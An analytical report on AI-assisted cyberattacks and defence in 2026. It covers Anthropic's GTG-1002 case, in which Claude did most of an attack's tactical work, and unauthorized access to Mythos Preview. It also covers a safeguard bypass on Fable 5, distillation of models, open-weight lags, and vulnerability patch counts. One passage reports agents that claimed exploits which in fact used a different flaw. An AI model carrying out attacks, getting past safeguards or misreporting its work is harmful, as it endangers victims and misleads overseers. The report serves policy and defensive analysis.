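After Anthropic's September 2026 report, The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking meaningful questions. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but the earlier report on GTG-1002 partly supports the complaint. That report names no victims and includes no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or traces of malicious files, that other defenders could look for in their own records.

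The September report is easier to verify. For several cases it lists addresses and domains that the attackers used. One case also has some independent support, since Microsoft had already described the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Outsiders can use such material to check that an attack took place, but they can't check what Claude contributed because Anthropic holds the conversations.

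The AI's share of the work is the most debatable part of the GTG-1002 report. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though the figure depends on what one counts. In one example, Claude worked for up to four hours and a person reviewed the results for up to ten minutes, so the person's share of the time was about 4%. But people also chose every target and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, including whether to go ahead with an attack. Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude, so it could not count the hours people spent planning or building the system elsewhere.

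Anthropic also relied on the attack's speed as proof of autonomy. Its announcement first said "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for someone typing by hand, but an ordinary script can match it. The speed therefore shows that the attack was automated, but not that an AI model made the decisions.

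As a rough comparison, Google said in September 2026, ten months after Anthropic's disclosure, that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, in which people approved the main steps, and suggests that the 80% to 90% figure should not be read as nearly complete autonomy. By November, Google had identified a system that analysed and exploited vulnerabilities with no human involved, and had linked it to activity against French websites, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

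### Why a count of bans does not measure prevented harm

Developers also publish totals, but they count different things. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year in connection with malicious cyber activity. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between early 2024 and October 2025, TurnTo23 reported. In November 2026 OpenAI said it was acting every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts used in campaigns to copy its models, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Such campaigns tend to use many accounts because they need huge numbers of answers from the models.

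The number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of attackers. Google found that some attackers register accounts automatically and use free trials one after another, so a hundred reported bans could all be of the same person.

The harm a ban prevents is the difference between what attackers would have done without it and what they did after it. Suppose a developer bans an attacker who would otherwise have broken into ten organizations. The ban prevents eight break-ins if it makes the attacker give up after two, but only one if the attacker switches to another model and still reaches nine. The developer records one ban in either case, so the number of bans does not measure how much harm they prevented.

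There is good evidence that some attackers come back after being disrupted or move to other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Help Net Security reports that a Chinese-linked group had a setup that let it send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. An attacker with such a setup might lose very little when one company closes an account.

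A refusal may not stop an operation. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The campaign went ahead, and the user later asked ChatGPT to edit a report about it, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations*. OpenAI linked the account to Chinese law enforcement and banned it.

Bans can still be worthwhile. Google considers the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers to attackers' use of AI, and replacing a banned account adds to that cost. Less determined attackers may give up, but developers rarely know which ones did because they can't observe banned users who don't return to their service.

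An increase in detections is just as hard to interpret. In these invented figures, a developer detects 200 campaigns in the first year and 300 in the second:

| | Campaigns | Share detected | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, if misuse rose | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| Second year, if monitoring improved | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Second year, if misuse fell and monitoring improved greatly | 600 | 50% | 300 |

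The published number is the same in all three versions of the second year. To tell which one is correct, the developer would need to know either the total number of campaigns or the share it detects.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If 40% of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably contained about 40% of all the fish.

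The same reasoning works, in principle, for misuse. Suppose that a developer finds 40 campaigns, outside investigators find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. These numbers are invented. The developer found 12 of the investigators' 30 campaigns, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all campaigns, the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 58 different campaigns (40 + 30 − 12), so both sides missed 42 of the estimated 100. The developer missed 60 of them. Because these numbers are small, chance alone would give the total a 95% range of about 65 to 130, even if the method's assumptions were all correct.

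The method assumes that both lists cover the same kind of campaign over the same period, and that analysts recognize every match. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a campaign more likely to be on the other. All of these assumptions are doubtful here.

The lists cover different things because developers and investigators look in different places. An investigator who examines a victim's computers may suspect that the attacker used AI but have no idea which model. Google's zero-day case is an example of this difficulty. A developer may find attackers who are still building their tools and have no victims yet, whom outside investigators would have little chance of finding.

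Matching banned accounts to activity that other companies have reported is possible but difficult. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banned accounts that overlapped with groups the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had reported under two different names. One clue was an email address used to register for ChatGPT and, reportedly, to send fraudulent messages. In another case, OpenAI found an overlap with a report by the security company Trellix. Without clues like these, analysts could easily count one campaign as two.

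The lists also influence each other. Outside researchers told Anthropic about the Central African operation, so it would appear on both lists even though Anthropic's monitoring had not found it on its own. Developers also share information with outsiders when they alert victims and security companies.

Finally, some campaigns are much easier to find than others. Both sides will probably notice one that attacks dozens of organizations in a few days, but both may miss a careful spy with one target. The table shows how such problems would change the invented example.

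| Problem | Better calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts overlooked 4 matches | 40 × 30 / 16 | 75 |
| 10 of the investigators' campaigns, none of them matches, used other developers' models | 40 × 20 / 12 | 67 |
| The developer found 4 of the 12 matches only through outside tips | 36 × 30 / 8 | 135 |
| Another 100 campaigns were too quiet for either side to find | None possible from these lists | 200 |

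The first two problems make the original estimate of 100 too high, and the other two make it too low. These errors may not cancel out, so the estimate is not even a reliable minimum.

A better estimate of how much monitoring misses would require developers to share a record of every confirmed campaign, including the ordinary ones they leave out of their reports. Each record would need the dates of the first and last known activity, the model involved, whether the developer's own monitoring or someone else's tip led to the discovery, and enough technical indicators to match it with outside records. Developers and investigators would also have to agree on what counts as one campaign.

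Much of this information is sensitive for victims and ongoing investigations, so a neutral body could match the lists privately and publish only the totals. With a third list, perhaps from another developer or a government agency, statisticians could test for some of the links between the lists. They still couldn't count campaigns too quiet for anyone to find.

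## Do access limits keep the capability from attackers?

A developer can monitor only the models it runs, and attackers may get the same capability by another route. They might use someone else's access to a restricted model, get past the safeguards on its public version, train a copy on its answers, or wait for another developer to build an equivalent. The defenders' head start over a given attacker ends as soon as one of these works:

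H = min(A, S, C, R) − D.

An attacker can get the capability through unauthorized access, a safeguard failure, a copy or a rival model. A developer that completely blocks three of these routes gains little if the fourth opens soon after defenders get access. In April 2026, one small group had unauthorized access on the same day that defenders got access.

### Unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

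On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Mythos Preview without permission. They had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that they had access before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

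One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group combined this person's credentials with information from a data leak at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. The leaked information helped the group guess the new model's online location.

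Fortune (2026) reported that the group used the model regularly for at least two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. The group reportedly built simple websites and attacked nobody. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes this restraint to the members' wish to avoid Anthropic's attention, which makes it less reassuring. Monitoring for cyber misuse may have discouraged them from attacking anyone, but it would have had little to detect in requests for websites.

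Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no breach outside the vendor's systems. In a statement to AFP, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, the company referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access". It did not tell reporters whether it had detected the group through its own monitoring before Bloomberg did.

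The claim that the group used the model harmlessly comes from Bloomberg's documents and an unnamed source, so it is plausible but hard to check. The group came in through a supplier, so stricter vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have stopped it. The group apparently used the model on a server and did not copy the weights. This limited the damage, because Anthropic could cut off access once it knew but could not have recalled stolen weights.

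### Bypassing the safeguards on Fable 5

A complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would give anyone the abilities of Mythos 5. This worried the US government, which had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards. Three days after Fable's release on 9 June, it ordered Anthropic to withhold both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July.

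According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. When Anthropic tried the same work on weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. The company was judging its own product while trying to get it back on the market, but the comparison was the right one to make, because a bypass shortens the head start only if it gives attackers something they could not already get.

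Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the original and repaired versions of the safeguards extraordinarily strong, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June. But the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

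Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate how severe a jailbreak is. The scale would cover how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people can learn it. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A jailbreak that scored high on all four would end defenders' head start over most attackers within days, unless Anthropic fixed it first.

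### Copying a model from its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and saves the answers. It then adjusts the student's weights θ to make those answers more likely, by minimizing

−Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ).

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student assigns to that answer. The developer needs a large number of the teacher's answers but does not need its weights.

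Safeguards make it harder to copy a model's capability by training another model on its answers, because the student model can learn only from what the teacher model answers. At the rates OpenAI measured for Astra, 100,000 requests for proof-of-concept exploits would produce 2,400 examples from a public account and 92,000 from an approved one. An approved account is therefore valuable for copying the model as well as for using it in attacks. But finding flaws also depends on general programming skill, which a student can learn from answers that there is no reason to block.

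A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is consistent with this. The Decoder reports that K3 did better than other open-weight models but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, and could not manage the hardest levels of exploit development. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained mostly on a public model's answers would be weakest on tasks the public model refused. But a model whose developer had done little training on exploits would have the same weakness, so the test is only weak evidence of distillation.

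Distillation also requires access to the teacher model. Limiting Mythos Preview to about fifty organizations therefore protected it from copying better than any classifier could have, but Anthropic gave up some of that protection when it released the same kind of model to the public under the name Fable.

### Rival developers and open-weight models

Another company can also reach the same level through its own work, as OpenAI did within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, after Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

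A rival model with similar safeguards doesn't help attackers much, but an open-weight model does, so researchers have tried to measure how far the best open models are behind the best closed ones.

The most relevant measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, on 70 short tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

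AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading closed model for cyber work even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged the leading closed models by more than seven months on this test, so AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

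Other estimates are similar. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that in June, Andrew Strait of AISI put the lag at perhaps five to seven months. 4o4 AI, relaying Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, describes a study that ranked models by how long their tasks take human experts. The study put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind.

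Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, reports a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber skill. For general ability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January, slightly more than the three months in Epoch's October 2025 study.

These figures show no clear trend. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models from 2025, so on its tests the gap has narrowed, while Epoch's general gap has widened a little. The two groups use different tests, and one strong release on either side of the gap can change the result by months.

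### How researchers calculate a lag

To calculate a lag, researchers take an open model's score, look for the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract one release date from the other. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

gap = D − T,

where D is the open model's release date and T is the date when a closed model first reached its score. On a general index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Fable 5, scored 60. The lag of 3.4 months therefore describes how old GLM-5.2's abilities were, not how long Z.ai would need to catch up with Fable.

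Past lags between closed and open models may understate how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview, because it was a large jump. Suppose that closed and open models both gain one point a month, with the open ones four months behind, and a new closed model then gains six points at once. At the same pace, open models would need ten months to match it, although every earlier measurement gave a lag of four. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

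Developers of open models may also speed up, because they know the jump is possible and can learn from published methods and from the closed models' answers. We can't tell from past lags which effect is larger.

### Why attacks may come earlier or later than benchmarks suggest

AISI's simulated network had no security staff trying to stop the model, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started inside the network, whereas real attackers first have to get in. A model that does well in such a test might fail against a well-defended company. Criminals also need time to build tools around a new model and learn what it does well. For these reasons, real attacks could come months after a model matches Mythos Preview on a benchmark.

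Other differences favour the attacker. AISI did not try to adapt the open models to its tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A human attacker can also help a model when it gets stuck. Open models can be very cheap, too. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

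Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the 71 succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁷¹ ≈ 97%.

But the attempts are not really independent. If V4-Pro lacks the skill for one essential step, all 71 will fail at that step. Low cost helps most with attacks that the model can sometimes carry out.

Attackers may also not need a model as good as Mythos Preview. In a personal blog post, jyn makes the strong claim that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, is already good and cheap enough for almost anyone to run attacks continuously with negligible human involvement. One Epoch AI finding supports part of this claim. In October, Epoch reported that the larger GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published those fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

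The fixes showed where to look, so this was easier than finding new vulnerabilities. But the browser was real, and anyone can download the model.

### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

If weaker public models could already do what Mythos Preview did, restricting it would have achieved little. ABC Money's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, tested this by running the same vulnerability claims through cheaper, less well-known models, which identified many of the same flaws. Anthropic's test of the Amazon findings had a similar result.

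In both cases somebody already knew about the flaws. Recognizing a mistake in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, small blocks of code that each do one job, and one of them contains a serious flaw. Given the flawed function, a small model detects the problem 90% of the time, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions.

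The model looks excellent if a tester shows it only the flawed function. If it has to check the whole program, it produces about 500 false reports and usually one correct one. An expert who spent half an hour on each report would need about 250 hours to check them all for the real flaw.

A good system can reduce that work by testing each report automatically, for example by trying to crash the program. If a test costs $1, dismissing all 500 false reports costs only $500. Small models could then compete with larger ones, as Hugging Face argued. This approach works less well for flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a website that shows one customer another customer's records. It also fails when a flaw comes from how distant parts of a program interact, because the small model may never process those parts together.

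Replications on known flaws show that unrestricted models can understand them, but not that a cheaper model would have found them before they were known. A fair test would give the restricted model and the cheaper one the same complete programs, the same budget and no hints, then count the real flaws and false reports from each. Tom's Hardware takes the sensible middle position that older models can find many of the same bugs, but more slowly.

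Defenders want to find every serious flaw, while attackers need only one they can exploit and can ignore software the model can't analyse well. A model too weak for defence may therefore still be good enough for attacks.

### How long a head start?

The table estimates when open models will match Mythos Preview by adding each measured lag to 7 April 2026, the date Anthropic announced the model. These estimates hold only if open models catch up as quickly after this jump in capability as they did before it.

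| Measurement | Lag | Open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, general ability | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI, simulated network, GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months | November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
| AISI, open models from 2025 | 6–10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |

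Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months points to a later date, between December 2026 and June 2027.

August now looks too early. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 that month, and the best closed models six to seven months earlier were still weaker than Mythos Preview. If Epoch counted those six to seven months back from its October analysis instead, GLM-5.3 would be at about the level of the best closed models of March or April, roughly equal to Mythos Preview. The best open model in the autumn was therefore either somewhat behind Mythos Preview or close to it.

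Uren went further in June, reading a joint warning from the Five Eyes, the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking allies, as an admission that nobody could keep these capabilities from malicious users any longer. That conclusion was premature for the strongest models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

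A reasonable estimate of the head start is therefore about six months for organizations that had Mythos Preview in April, and possibly a few months more if the jump was hard to repeat. By the same estimate, organizations that joined Glasswing in June had about four months. Security teams that could first apply for a Mythos model on 6 October had almost no head start, although newer models such as Mythos 5.1 may give them an advantage.

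Developers of open-weight models can give defenders a short head start. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to repair a few urgent flaws but not to update a hospital's equipment. Papadatos, a critic of open release, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

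## Does early access lead to repaired software?

A head start protects people only if they are running repaired software when the head start ends. Before then, a model has to propose a possible flaw, someone has to confirm it and report it to the maintainer, the maintainer has to publish a patch, and users have to install it. By November 2026, early access had led to repairs in batches of hundreds where a company searched its own code and had staff to fix it. Repairs came much more slowly in open-source software, where reports come from outside and volunteers often do the work.

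### Anthropic's first count

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, about six weeks after launching Project Glasswing. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. The model rated 6,202 of these high or critical, the two most serious grades.

| Step, 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, as rated by the model | 6,202 |
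| Candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reports to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Patches | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. About 91% of the candidates they and Anthropic examined were real, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. If the remaining candidates were confirmed at the same rate, the 6,202 candidates would include almost 3,900 serious flaws.

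The 530 reports include 175 findings that Anthropic sent without further checks because the maintainers had asked for them that way, so the reports are not simply a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws of this severity.

Only 1.2% of the serious candidate flaws had been patched, compared with 14% of those Anthropic had reported. The lower figure mostly reflects Anthropic's backlog of unreported flaws, which maintainers didn't yet know about.

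Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on security, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He was right that few flaws had been repaired. The secrecy is harder to judge, because details of an unpatched flaw would also help attackers.

Anthropic gave several explanations for the low number. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day limit for private disclosure, so more patches were on the way. It was also probably undercounting patches, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. But it conceded that its reports were adding work for people who already had too much to do. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

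On average, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch. This average can include only flaws that already have a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

### The count in November

Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard for flaws of every severity. In May it listed 1,596 reports across 281 projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported 97 patches at that time. The table compares these figures with those on the dashboard of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

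| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |

More patches arrived, as Anthropic had expected, and the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled over 23 weeks. But each week in that period, maintainers received about 149 new reports and published about 23 patches. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

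Maintainers won't need to patch all 5,087 reported flaws, because some of the reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, without an outside check. The security firms had confirmed the other 1,862 flaws before reporting them. Even if all 629 patches were for confirmed flaws, only about a third of the confirmed flaws would have a patch. Almost seven months had passed since Glasswing launched, about as long as the head start probably lasted.

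Checking was also still slow. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, or 17% of the total, and found 6,009 of them real. Anthropic and the firms had not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws because they lacked the capacity.

The firms' 94% success rate shows how often the model described a real fault in the code, whether or not the fault was worth repairing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code.

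### VulnCheck's lower count

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found far fewer repairs. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), written by Patrick Garrity, examines Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On 2 November the ledger marked 217 findings as fixed. Garrity called the result a staggering failure.

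The 7,349 entries in the ledger break down as follows:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Infosecurity Magazine got two percentages wrong when it covered this analysis. The 4,866 reported findings are 13% of all 37,966 candidates and 92% of the 5,276 that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn, but the magazine described them as almost 13% of the smaller group. The 217 repaired are 0.57% of all candidates, but the magazine put their share at less than 0.5%.

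Even the correct figure of 0.57% says little about maintainers, because Anthropic had not reported most of the candidates to anyone. The two counts of repairs lead to quite different shares:

| | 217 fixed (ledger) | 629 patched (dashboard) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 37,966 candidates | 0.57% | 1.7% |
| Share of 5,087 reports | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The ledger and the dashboard show nearly the same number of findings reported by Anthropic, but they differ on how many were fixed. Delays in recording repairs may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's disclosure policy is normally to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, and the ledger may not mark a finding as fixed until then. Anthropic also updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk.

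The gap already existed in June, when Garrity found 27 fixes and Anthropic had announced 88 advisories (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). In September, Garrity found 202 in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

Garrity claims that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November while adding nearly 12,000 candidates. This is correct for the ledger, but the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 in the same period. Repairs had not stalled as badly as the ledger suggests, though they were still far behind discoveries. The dashboard is probably closer to the truth, but outsiders can't fully check it while hundreds of the repaired flaws remain anonymous entries.

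His criticism of quality has better support. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had graded by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Overstating severity matters when a maintainer has time for only a few repairs and must choose among them.

Duplicates were another problem, rising in the ledger from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. Anthropic found that many findings it had reported duplicated others of its own, and it stopped counting the duplicates. By then the maintainers may already have spent time on both the original and the duplicate.

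Delay also makes findings less useful. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The patches were good for users, but early access to Mythos Preview did not lead to them.

### Flaws in private software

Anthropic announced in October that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own open-source scanning had found another 5,500 by October. Of the combined total, more than 33,000 had so far been rated high or critical.

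Comparing this total with VulnCheck's 217 doesn't show what share of the flaws found were fixed, because the two counts cover different sets of software. The partners searched largely their own software and counted flaws they had verified, while VulnCheck counted repairs in open-source projects that Anthropic had scanned. A flaw in a bank's private payment system, for example, would appear only in the partners' count.

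The 129,000 figure also comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate is plausible if the other partners had similar results, but partners with more to report may have been more likely to answer. Partners that use the same library may also have each counted the same flaw.

Repairs to private software are difficult to check from outside. When an open-source maintainer fixes a flaw, anyone can read the change. A company that runs its own online service can fix the code on its servers without telling customers, who have nothing to install. A company that sells closed software publishes its fixes, but it may combine several repairs in one update and need not explain how it found each flaw.

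Some indirect evidence suggests that partners were fixing many flaws. In May, Anthropic noted that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But neither fact shows how many of these flaws were found by Mythos Preview, or how many remained unfixed.

An independent auditor could answer much of this question without publishing anything dangerous. The auditor could pick 100 findings at random from a partner's list and inspect the repaired code in confidence. If 70 had working patches, the share for the whole list would probably be between about 61% and 79%. The auditor could then check how many of the partner's machines were running the patched version.

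### Why Firefox went better than curl

Mozilla's Firefox browser is the clearest success. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

The comparison suggests that the newer model helped a lot, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time or looked at different code. The fixes still count as repairs, whichever model led to them.

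The results for curl were much less encouraging. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said on 6 November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of the 34 with available results, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment.

Stenberg had confirmed six of the 25 decided reports, or 24%. Even if all nine undecided reports turned out to be real, the total would be 15 of 34, or 44%, less than half the 94% that the security firms reported.

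Both rates can be right. The firms' rate covers findings from hundreds of projects, and the firms don't have to decide whether a fault is worth fixing. A maintainer does, and may reject a report because the fault doesn't let an attacker do anything new. People have also searched curl for flaws for many years, so there may be few left to find. Stenberg had a similar result with an earlier batch in May, when he judged that three of five findings from Mythos Preview were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

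Mozilla had the advantage of running the search itself. Its engineers knew the code, could discard bad findings before anyone wrote a report, and could put the fixes straight into the next version. At curl, a small team had to work through an outsider's findings.

Anthropic's commercial customers had an advantage similar to Mozilla's. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning tool, Claude Security, they used it with Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. They made over twenty times as many repairs as open-source maintainers had by then, with a weaker model than the one used in the open-source scan. Nobody has shown that the flaws were as serious as those in that scan. Still, who owns the code and how much time they have seem to matter more than how well the model finds flaws.

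After the 271 repairs to Firefox, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more high-severity vulnerabilities in the browser. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that Mozilla has since patched them, whereas Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* (2026) puts the number fixed at over 60. Some of these flaws may have been in new code, and some may have escaped the earlier search, so companies need to search their software more than once.

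### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October OpenAI searched for flaws in the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, which also runs Android phones and most cloud servers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of AI agents first picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel. A second group searched that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.

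Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw on isolated virtual machines and succeeded for 1,724 flaws, or 75%. The most promising flaws went to agents that wrote exploits and tested them on a standard version of Linux with its usual protections on. These agents produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access (full control of the machine). Some exploits used the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. To exploit any of them, an attacker must already have some access to the machine.

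The run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's usual API prices, or about $1,280 for each vulnerability. That doesn't include the cost of having researchers review every exploit and patch before anything went to the Linux maintainers. Hacking competitions have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for an exploit of this kind.

People still had to check the agents' work. In an earlier run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of those exploits gained root access through a different flaw from the one assigned. A maintainer who received such a report might have repaired the wrong code and left the exploited flaw in place. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw.

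Several accounts implied that the 948 vulnerabilities had been fixed. Leong (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* that the model had "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws. TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, makes the same claim. The title of OpenAI's post, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, could be read the same way, but the post says only that the model "generated patches". A generated patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and users install it.

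When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws (6.4%) had a patch in the main version of Linux, and another 43 had patches waiting to be added. People were already reporting or discussing 299 of the flaws publicly.

OpenAI's work didn't necessarily cause those 61 repairs. TechRadar notes that maintainers had already made them by the time OpenAI finished its analysis, and other researchers were submitting their own findings. The run is therefore weaker evidence for the benefits of early access than it appears from the headlines. The run also shows how often people searching independently find the same flaws. If almost a third of the flaws were already public, attackers with a good model could probably find many of the rest.

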